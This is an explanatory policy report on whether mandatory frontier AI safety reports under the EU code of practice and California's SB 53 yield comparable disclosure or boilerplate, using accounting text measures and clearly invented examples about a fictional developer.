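# Mandatory frontier AI safety reports: comparable disclosure or boilerplate?

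## What a safety report is and how boilerplate can be measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California law counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while the model learns. Developers usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with each frontier model. The card describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework is the developer's standing policy on severe risks, such as help with making a biological weapon, and applies from one model to the next. It often defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

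Until 2025 developers wrote these documents voluntarily, and the results were uneven. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual series, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about a model's data, computing, testing and use. The thirteen companies averaged 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the researchers revised the indicators and added companies for 2025, so the scores are not directly comparable. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Most companies reported safety tests, but often with too little detail about the method for an outsider to repeat them. Five of the largest developers ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason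 to seek a high one.

Two sets of rules have since made parts of this practice a duty. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU code) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Its signatories give a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release or substantially modify a frontier model. A compliance framework is a safety framework that a developer writes to meet a legal duty while also keeping its voluntary policy.

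Supporters of such duties expect them to make companies that published nothing publish something, and to make companies that each used their own headings adopt shared ones. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a study of American disclosure laws, argues more generally that journalists and consumer groups can investigate, but only government can compel disclosure and require comparable metrics, format and timing.

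Pessimists expect mandatory reports to become boilerplate, text so general that it would be equally true of other companies or models. They argue that engineers write voluntary system cards largely for other engineers, but once a wrong or incomplete sentence can bring a penalty, lawyers read every line and prefer statements that nobody can hold against the company. Accounting regulators have long worried about this. Hans Hoogervorst, then head of the International Accounting Standards Board, warned that longer reports do not help if companies write the extra text to reduce legal or reputational exposure, and that boilerplate may even give them places to hide things.

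Both predictions could be true. A reporting requirement might make companies that disclosed almost nothing disclose more, while making those that used to write frankly less frank. The average score would then hardly change, which is one reason to be careful about what a "better" report means.

### Four qualities of a report

Specificity is the extent to which a text gives names, numbers, dates and results particular to its subject. Comparability is the extent to which a reader can compare the same item across companies, models or years. A report is timely if it arrives while readers can still act on it, and accurate if its statements are true.

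A report can have any of these qualities without the others. If ten developers all tick yes on a form with two boxes, "Biological risk assessed?" and "Remaining risk acceptable?", their reports are fully comparable but contain almost no information. If a team writes four pages about a laboratory test it invented, explaining why two graders disagreed and what it would do differently, the report is very specific, but its results can't be compared with a rival's because no rival ran that test. A card published on launch day with a miscounted score is specific and timely but wrong. A corrected score published after the company has replaced the model is accurate but too late for anyone who had to decide whether to rely on that model.

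Repeated text also needs careful interpretation. A developer that runs the same test in the same way on every new model should describe it in the same words each time, because new wording would suggest that the method had changed. America's Financial Accounting Standards Board says that for information to be comparable, "like things must look alike and different things must ...". A method section that never changes meets the first requirement, but a form on which everyone ticks "yes" fails the second because it makes models that differ in danger look the same.

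### Three measures from accounting research

Accounting researchers study tens of thousands of annual reports, so they have had to define boilerplate as something a computer can count. Three of their measures apply fairly directly to safety reports.

The first looks for stock phrases. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, studied the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries. They listed every run of four consecutive words within a sentence and flagged the sentences containing a run that appears in at least 60% of the documents from the company's home country. Writers working independently rarely hit on the same four words in the same order, so a run that common suggests copying. They then took out sentences with the very commonest runs, those in more than 80% of the country's documents or at least 75% of documents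 worldwide, because these tend to be harmless grammar ("as a result of") or wording that comes from regulation. What remains gives the score:

boilerplate = words in flagged sentences ÷ all words in the report

The second measure counts specific details. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, contrast "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" with a version that names neither the business segment nor the supplier. Their software identifies persons, locations, organisations, percentages, dollar amounts, times and dates.

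specificity = number of such items ÷ all words in the section

To check the measure, the researchers asked accounting students to rate a sample of risk disclosures by hand. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's. That is respectable for a crude count, but the count explains only about a quarter of the variation in the students' ratings.

The third measure compares a text with last year's. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, applied it to the section of American annual reports in which managers discuss results. They reasoned that a discussion which hardly changes after the business has changed a great deal is probably uninformative. The tool is cosine similarity. Treat each document as a list of word counts, a for this year and b for last year, and compute

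similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Brown and Tucker refined this by giving very common words less weight and correcting for length. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) used a simpler related measure called "stickiness", which is the share of a report's words that are in sentences repeating at least one eight-word phrase from the company's previous report.

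Lang and Stice-Lawrence also use cosine similarity to measure comparability, by taking a company's median similarity to peers in its industry. Their study therefore counts words shared with other companies in a report's favour but shared phrases against it. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell real comparability from making unlike things look alike. A common template for system cards would raise both the comparability score and the boilerplate score.

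### Two invented paragraphs

Here is how a developer might report a test of whether its model helps people with dangerous biology.

> We take biological risk seriously. Before release, we conducted extensive evaluations with internal teams and external experts. The results did not indicate that the model poses a significant risk. We will continue to monitor this area and to improve our safeguards.

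And here is another way.

> In March 2026, Harrow Labs asked 40 biology graduates in Leeds to plan the growth of a harmless virus. Graduates with access to the model got 61% of the steps right, compared with 38% for those with only a search engine. Mira Osei, who marked the plans, judged five good enough to follow.

Suppose ten developers have published system cards. "We will continue to" appears in seven of them and "internal teams and external" in six, while no other four-word sequence from either paragraph appears in more than three. Suppose also that a year later each company reports on its next model. The generic paragraph is unchanged, and the specific one differs in five words: the month, the year, the two percentages (now 74% and 39%) and the number of usable plans (now eleven).

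| Measure | Generic paragraph | Specific paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 59% (24 of 41 words) | 0% |
| Specific items per 1,000 words | 0 | 111 (6 items in 54 words) |
| Cosine similarity, one year to the next | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Stickiness, one year to the next | 88% | 35% |

For scale, the median American annual report in Dyer and colleagues' sample has about 51 specific items per 1,000 words, and 29% of its words are in boilerplate sentences, meaning sentences that contain a phrase shared by at least 75% of companies.

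Cosine similarity gives the result a reader would hope for in the first two rows, but not in the third. There, the advantage that the model gives a graduate over a search engine grew from 23 percentage points to 35 between the two years. A safety report exists to reveal this kind of change, yet it barely affects the similarity score, which is 0.95. A reader who took that score as a sign of boilerplate would be wrong, because the unchanged wording makes the two results comparable.

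Stickiness does better, but partly by luck, because in three of the four sentences a changed figure leaves no run of eight unchanged words. If the second and third sentences were joined with "and" in both years, the score would rise from 35% to 75% with no difference in content.

The specificity count also has flaws. It gives "Leeds" the same weight as "61%". It leaves out the number of graduates tested, because a plain number is not among the seven kinds of item, although a result from 40 people deserves more weight than one from four. Dyer and colleagues partly correct for this with a separate count of informative numbers that excludes dates and section numbers. A company that knew about the score could also raise it easily by naming its offices.

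None of these measures can assess accuracy. If the true figure were 81%, every score in the table would be the same. Hope and colleagues explicitly assume that companies can give or withhold detail but cannot give false content. Securities law lends that assumption some support, but it is a large assumption to make about a new reporting duty with few enforcement cases behind it. The measures also cannot detect a test that the developer ran and left out.

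Another problem with the stock-phrase measure is that it was built for thousands of documents per country, and there are only a few frontier developers. With ten cards, one company's choice of words can push a phrase over the 60% line. The method also discards the most common phrases as harmless or regulatory, so it would miss a sentence that every developer copied from the same template.

A high boilerplate score is not always a bad sign. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019), a study of twenty years of American share offerings, found some efficiency gains associated with more boilerplate. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that standard text may make an anomaly easier to spot. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) gives the example of Baxter International, a medical-products company that had filed very similar reports for years. In its report for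 2009, Baxter warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" over an infusion pump, whereas the previous report had mentioned only possible additional charges. Baxter recalled the pump about ten weeks after filing. Anyone who compared the two reports could easily have found the warning, but investors seem not to have compared them.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

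That last detail suggests that somebody also has to use the report, and nothing in its text can guarantee that. Fung and colleagues describe disclosure as a cycle. A law makes an organisation produce new information, and users notice it, weigh it and act on it. The organisation then notices their response, weighs it and changes its conduct. The cycle fails if any step fails. In their account, disclosure generally works only when the information becomes "embedded" in the routines that both users and managers already follow to make choices.

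Their contrasting cases are restaurants and hospitals. Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade when they choose where to eat, and owners see its effect on their revenue. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Laws on reporting medical errors addressed a more serious problem, an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 American deaths a year, but as of 2004 they had not worked. Telling an error from bad luck took expert investigation. Patients chose hospitals on their doctor's or family's advice, when they had a choice at all. Few people were present when an error happened, so accurate reporting was very hard to enforce.

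Fung and colleagues also distinguish between having effects and being effective. Nutrition labels changed what people bought, but some dieters switched to products that were low in fat and high in calories, which was the wrong effect. A safety-report duty could also have the wrong effect if developers moved staff from running tests to documenting them.

Frontier safety reports look more like the hospital case than the restaurant one. Deciding whether a model has reached a risk tier takes expert judgement, and outsiders seldom observe the tests. Diners who avoid a C-grade restaurant protect their own health, but customers choosing a chatbot bear almost none of the risk that a stranger will use it to plan an attack. Consumer choice therefore does little to make this kind of disclosure work. The plausible users are regulators, business customers, insurers, researchers and journalists, and each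 group's influence depends on whether developers have reason to care how it responds. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that such systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. Those that improved had well-organised groups representing users, benefited at least some of the disclosers, and provided information people could understand.

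Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this line of thought to AI law in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They focus on training data, and in particular on AB 2013, a California statute that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used. They identify three fallacies, each a gap between what a disclosure policy is meant to achieve and what it can achieve.

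The specification gap is the difference between a policy's goal and the disclosure it requires. Someone who wants to know whether a model learned from their data needs a way to query the dataset, but AB 2013 requires only a general description. Safety reports can have a similar gap. To judge whether a model falls below a risk tier, a reader needs the threshold, the test, the comparison group and the score, but a developer could fulfil a duty to "summarise" an assessment without disclosing any of them.

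The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what companies actually do. Shen and colleagues respond to advocates who call AI disclosures "nutrition labels" by citing the enforcement record of real ones. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it won two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and outsiders can seldom tell from a finished model what data its developer used to train it. Safety claims are easier to check in principle, because anyone with enough access can rerun the tests, but Wan and colleagues found that only some developers give outside evaluators access before release.

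The impact gap can remain even when a disclosure is well specified and enforced. Readers may not understand it or may have no better product to switch to, and companies may respond in unintended ways. When the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, declarations of sesame went up because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty than omission. An AI developer could similarly list every risk its lawyers can think of. The report would be complete and true, but it would do little to help readers find the risk that matters.

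## The Model Report under the EU code

The main reader of a Model Report is the AI Office, which has technical staff and legal powers that hospital patients never had. The public gets at most a summary, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a report is specific or boilerplate.

### Who must report and what signing does

The EU AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops one and supplies it in the EU. It places further duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to a summary of Article 55 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess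 and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

The Model Report belongs to the code's chapter on safety and security; the other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. The Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to comply, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models covered. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. That would make the reports harder to compare, because a small office that can read ten differently structured reports side by side could not do the same with three hundred.

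Signing the code changes how a company proves its compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), signatories may rely on the code as proof, and the Commission will mainly monitor whether they follow it. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

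The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either. The number of signatories is a poor guide to the number of Model Reports because companies with no systemic-risk model may also sign the safety chapter.

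### What the report contains

Commitment 7 of the safety chapter has seven measures, and the first five set out the contents of the report.

Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model's design, training method and data, what it can do, how it tends to behave and what tools it can use. The report also explains how the model differs from the developer's other models and how people use or will use it, including to build or test further models. The last item, a model specification, sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt, which is the standing text a model receives before a user writes anything.

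The code does not state how detailed the specification must be. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan (2026) argues that it should include every detail that could significantly affect the model's risks, because the AI Office needs it to judge whether the developer's safeguards fit those risks. The instruction "Do not assist with the construction of CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) is not detailed enough by this standard, because a reader can't tell whether the model may still give general facts about such weapons.

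Chan would ask developers to explain fewer conflicts between principles. OpenAI's published specification has more than 30 principles, and even 30 make 435 pairs, so Chan would require explanations only for conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk, such as honesty against withholding dangerous information. Chan would also ask for more system prompts, covering every one of the developer's own products that uses the model. The prompt for xAI's chat product, for example, gave Grok 4 an instruction about handling loaded political questions that was missing from the prompt for outside developers.

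Chan also suggests how the AI Office could catch omissions. If a company advertises that a model can work alone, it presumably has intentions about the model's autonomy, and the AI Office can ask why the specification leaves them out. All of this is Chan's interpretation, which the AI Office may reject.

Measure 7.2 covers the report's central judgement, that the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer gives a detailed justification, including the safety margin it allowed for errors in its assessment. It lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which might include the model gaining access to laboratory equipment. It also describes how it decided to go ahead and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

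Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report its risk estimates and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, the developer must describe the tasks, the scoring and what the testers did to bring out the model's full ability, and compare the scores with human results "where applicable". It must also describe every safeguard and that safeguard's limitations. For the next six months, it must describe how it intends to develop the model further, how later models may differ and what new safeguards it plans.

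The most unusual item in Measure 7.3 is raw material. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Because the choice is random, the developer can't pick the flattering ones. But five is a small number. If a model does something alarming in a share p of its test runs, the chance that five random runs include at least one case is

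1 − (1 − p)⁵

This comes to 97% when p is 50%, 41% when p is 10%, and 5% when p is 1%. A reader would need about 300 examples for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. The AI Office can ask for more afterwards. The developer must also include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but the developer decides which runs those are.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer adds any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explains how it chose the evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators must justify that with one of two reasons: either the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, or the developer looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. The AI Office is still working out what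 "qualified" should mean in practice. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on that question.

Measure 7.5 covers information that matters beyond the model being reported, such as a much more efficient design, or written reasoning that people find harder to follow than an earlier model's.

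### A timeline for one model

Measures 7.6 and 7.7 govern updates and deadlines. To see how they work together, suppose Harrow Labs, the invented developer with the biology test, launches a model called Alder in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027 and gives it a web browser three months later. The dates in this example ignore public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Rule in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Harrow notifies the Commission that Alder is a systemic-risk model | Harrow must confirm its safety framework within four weeks |
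| 1 February | Evaluation teams start work | At least 20 business days suits most tests |
| 15 February | Harrow confirms its framework | No later than two weeks before launch |
| 22 February | Last day to give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 1 March | Alder launches and the Model Report is due | By the time the model reaches the market |
| 22 March | Last day for the full report if Harrow sent an interim one | Up to 15 business days' delay |
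| 28 May | Harrow confirms an updated report that covers the browser | Before the change reaches the market |
| 1 June | The browser goes live | |
| 4 June | Last day to give the AI Office the update | Five business days after confirmation |
| 4 December | Next renewal is due | Every six months |

The AI Office does not have to approve the model at any step in this sequence. Harrow can sell Alder once it has sent its report, even if no one has read the report.

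Harrow can use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to cover only Measures 7.2 and 7.5. For three weeks after launch, the AI Office could therefore have Harrow's argument that Alder is acceptably safe, but not the test results, the random examples or the outside evaluators' reports. The same delay is available for updates, so the full report on the browser could arrive as late as 25 June, more than three weeks after the browser went live.

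The five-day limits start when a document is "confirmed", meaning it has received the approvals required by the company's own procedures. This does little harm for a deliberate change such as the browser, because Harrow must finish the update and a full risk assessment before the change reaches customers. It matters more for events that Harrow did not choose, such as attackers finding a way around Alder's safeguards. Harrow should then update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", and a slow approval process would delay the start of the five days. A separate commitment sets firmer deadlines for serious incidents. Harrow would have to send an initial report within two days of learning that Alder was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

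The six-monthly renewal applies only to a developer's most capable models and has three exceptions. Harrow can skip it if Alder's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if Alder counts as similarly safe for every systemic risk. An outside change, such as a better test, could still require an update under the general rule, but only if it gives Harrow reasonable grounds to think its justification no longer holds.

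Every updated report must include a changelog with a version number, a date, and an account of what changed and why. This could be one of the most useful requirements in the code, because readers won't have to compare successive reports themselves, which Baxter's investors seem not to have done.

### Models that count as similarly safe

Developers often release smaller or cheaper versions of a model, and repeating the whole assessment for each would produce much duplicate text. The code therefore reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

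A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025, or if it has gone through the full risk assessment and the AI Office already has its Model Report. In both cases, the developer must have enough information about the reference model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions for each risk. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk. Third, the developer knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. If Harrow released a smaller model, Alder Mini, that scored below Alder on general knowledge, biology and hacking, it would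 probably qualify.

Harrow would still have to send the AI Office a Model Report on Alder Mini, including its reasons for claiming the exemption. But it would not need outside evaluators, six-monthly renewals or a public summary. If Alder later lost its status as a safe reference, Harrow would have six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

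The wording seems to prevent developers from comparing each model to a slightly weaker predecessor until the latest is much more dangerous than the first. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemption has skipped part of it. A larger weakness is that models from before July 2025 can serve as references even though the AI Office never received a Model Report about them. The comparison then depends on whatever the developer wrote voluntarily at the time.

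### The full report and the public summary

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must keep it confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Developers also keep more detailed records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after launch and hand them over on request.

Under Measure 10.2, developers publish a summarised version of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the assessment results and the safeguards. The measure sets no deadline or format, whereas California's SB 53 ties publication to a model's release.

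Whether a developer must publish depends on how "necessary" is read, and the code does not say who decides. On a narrow reading, a developer that has assessed the risks itself and sent the full report to the AI Office need not publish anything. Publication is nearly always necessary on a broad reading, because outside researchers regularly find problems that developers miss, and so help to assess the risks well. The code slightly favours the broad reading, because signatories are supposed to read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Still, a developer that wanted to publish little could easily defend the narrow one. The European Commission lists signatories on its page about the code but does not collect summaries there, so a reader has to look for them company by company.

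### Which clauses leave room for boilerplate

The invented generic paragraph about biological risk, which mentions "extensive evaluations" but gives no numbers, would clearly fail Measure 7.3 because it has no results, tasks, scoring or human baseline. It would nearly pass as a public summary under Measure 10.2, since it describes the result of an assessment at a high level and lacks only a sentence about safeguards. The code therefore requires much more detail in the report to the regulator than in the public summary.

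In the full report, the clauses hardest to satisfy with boilerplate require material specific to one model, such as random test outputs, a system prompt or a changelog, which a company can't copy from another company's report. The list of conditions under which the safety argument would fail is nearly as effective against boilerplate, because later events can show that a condition has come true. The duty to describe each safeguard's limitations also helps, because if a company lists none, an outside tester could easily prove it wrong.

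Other clauses of the code are looser. Developers may give risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". They need only give a "high-level" account of their plans for the next six months, and the AI Office agrees that these plans may change. A report may also refer to documents the developer has already sent, which avoids repetition but could leave the AI Office to piece together the current position from several older files.

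The design is weaker on comparability. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. But companies are not required to set the same thresholds or run the same tests. The AI Office could therefore receive ten highly specific reports and still be unable to tell which model is most dangerous. Its best remedy may be its right to ask questions, since it could ask every provider the same ones.

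A common template would help, but it could also spread stock phrases. The Commission provides a standard form for the code's transparency chapter, but its page on the code offers none for Model Reports. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has released an unofficial public-domain template for safety frameworks, with sections on what a Model Report contains and when to update it. One version includes example wording for risk tiers, which METR says is customisable and "not prescribed by the Code of Practice".

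Official help has so far concentrated on other parts of the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, analyses Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It includes a detailed checklist for defining those responsibilities. The Commission's digital department is listed as its author, but it is a study offering interpretation and recommendations, and the checklist is not binding. It would affect Model Reports only indirectly, by clarifying who is responsible for them. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that aims to have the code applied consistently. On 17 July 2026 the taskforce discussed how information about real-world use could feed into risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright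 transparency*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company whose turnover exceeds €500 million.

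The European Commission's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). It reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient. Companies also prepared for enforcement. OpenAI, for example, published a document mapping its practices to the code. Daws (2026) described the document in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* two days before enforcement began.

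On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a Euractiv article based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that the Commission asked companies how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

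Most of these subjects belong in a Model Report anyway. The AI Office may have found the reports too thin, or it may have written to companies that had not sent any. Virkkunen did not name the recipients and said only that some providers already in close contact with the Commission did not receive requests.

The same round of requests suggests that public summaries of Model Reports may be poor. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission has a form for it. Euractiv had earlier found that many companies gave only sketchy information or none. The Commission has now asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published the form. A legal duty with a standard form was evidently not enough to produce good summaries while nobody could be fined. Summaries of Model Reports are subject to a weaker duty,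 and the Commission's page has no form for them.

The AI Office's ability to read the full reports closely depends partly on its staffing. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit group, told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years" and that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

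*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such incidents are a good test of the reporting system because the code gives a serious incident as one example of a reason to update a Model Report. The AI Office can check whether the company updated its report and whether the changelog mentions the incident.

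### Do the duties delay releases?

A common objection to European rules is that companies will launch their models elsewhere first. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (29 June 2026) examines this using 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

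The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 cases across the two markets. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law, which restricts training on personal data. This gives some support to the general form of the objection. Co-author John Lidiard told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take the risk of such delays into account.

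The evidence does not extend to the AI Act. The study found no strong sign that the Act had delayed any release, and in the first five months of 2026, when the reporting duties already applied, the four companies neither delayed nor withheld any publicly released model in the EU. But the Act's rules for these models covered only ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet impose fines during that time. A company might ignore a duty that carries no penalty but still hold back a launch once penalties exist.

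The code's terms give some reason to expect short delays at most. The AI Office does not have to approve a launch, and the 15-day extension lets a developer launch before its report is finished. Testing would take longer, since the code considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases. A developer that already tests its models that thoroughly before an American launch would have little extra delay in the EU. One that doesn't would have to test sooner or launch later in the EU. The UK has similar data protection law but no equivalent of the AI Act, so if the Act causes delays, the gap between EU and UK releases should widen after August 2026.

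## Transparency reports under California, New York and Illinois law

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its own website by the day it releases a model. The developer doesn't have to send the report to any agency, whereas Model Reports under the EU code go mainly to the regulator. New York and Illinois have copied most of California's arrangement, with a few additions.

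### What developers must publish at release

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines two classes of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

When releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish its website address, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its safety framework.

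The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A large developer could therefore write a complete report without discussing the risk that its model helps someone poison 30 people.

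The Act has each large developer set out in its own framework when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. If two companies each gave a model a web browser, only one might publish a new report. The Act also does not require a developer to update a report when it learns something new about a model's risks, whereas the EU code does.

In its findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the Act provides no template and no common tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, acknowledges that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

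### How short a report could be

Suppose Harrow Labs, the invented developer of Alder, is a large developer and wants to publish as little as the law allows.

| Required item | Minimal entry |
|---|---|
| Website | (the address of Harrow's home page) |
| Contact | (an email address) |
| Release date | 1 March 2027 |
| Languages | English, French and Spanish |
| Output | Text |
| Intended uses | General assistance at home and at work |
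| Restrictions | Users must follow our usage policy |
| Risk assessments | We assessed Alder for the catastrophic risks in our framework. |
| Results | Alder did not reach any risk tier that requires further safeguards. |
| Outside evaluators | Outside experts took part in one assessment. |
| Other steps | Our safety committee reviewed the results before release. |

The four safety summaries come to 36 words. They would score zero on Hope and colleagues' measure of specificity.

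A court might not accept all of these entries. The Act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to give the public timely and accurate information. A judge could decide that only mentioning that assessments took place does not summarise them. "One assessment" is also a thin account of the extent to which outsiders took part. But the committee's analysis supports a lenient reading, and the Act only encourages developers to match industry best practice. The entry on results is probably the safest, because it reports a result.

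This entry also leaves out the most information. Suppose Harrow's framework requires further safeguards once biology graduates using a model get 80% of the steps right in Harrow's virus-growing test. Graduates using the previous model got 61%, and those using Alder got 74%. Harrow could truthfully publish the same sentence about both models, even though the gap to the threshold has shrunk from 19 percentage points to six. Adding just six words, "74%, against a threshold of 80%", would reveal this.

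A large developer is unlikely to publish so little while its rivals publish long system cards. But a developer that wanted to disclose less than before could cut a great deal without violating the Act.

### System cards, redactions and false statements

The Act treats a developer as having complied if it includes the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, so the developer doesn't have to repeat that information in a second document. The four summaries can therefore appear anywhere in a long card, under any headings the developer chooses.

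Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But developers rarely need to redact a document made of summaries. Harrow would have to explain itself if it wrote a full account of its biology test and blacked out the 74%, but not if it left the figure out from the start.

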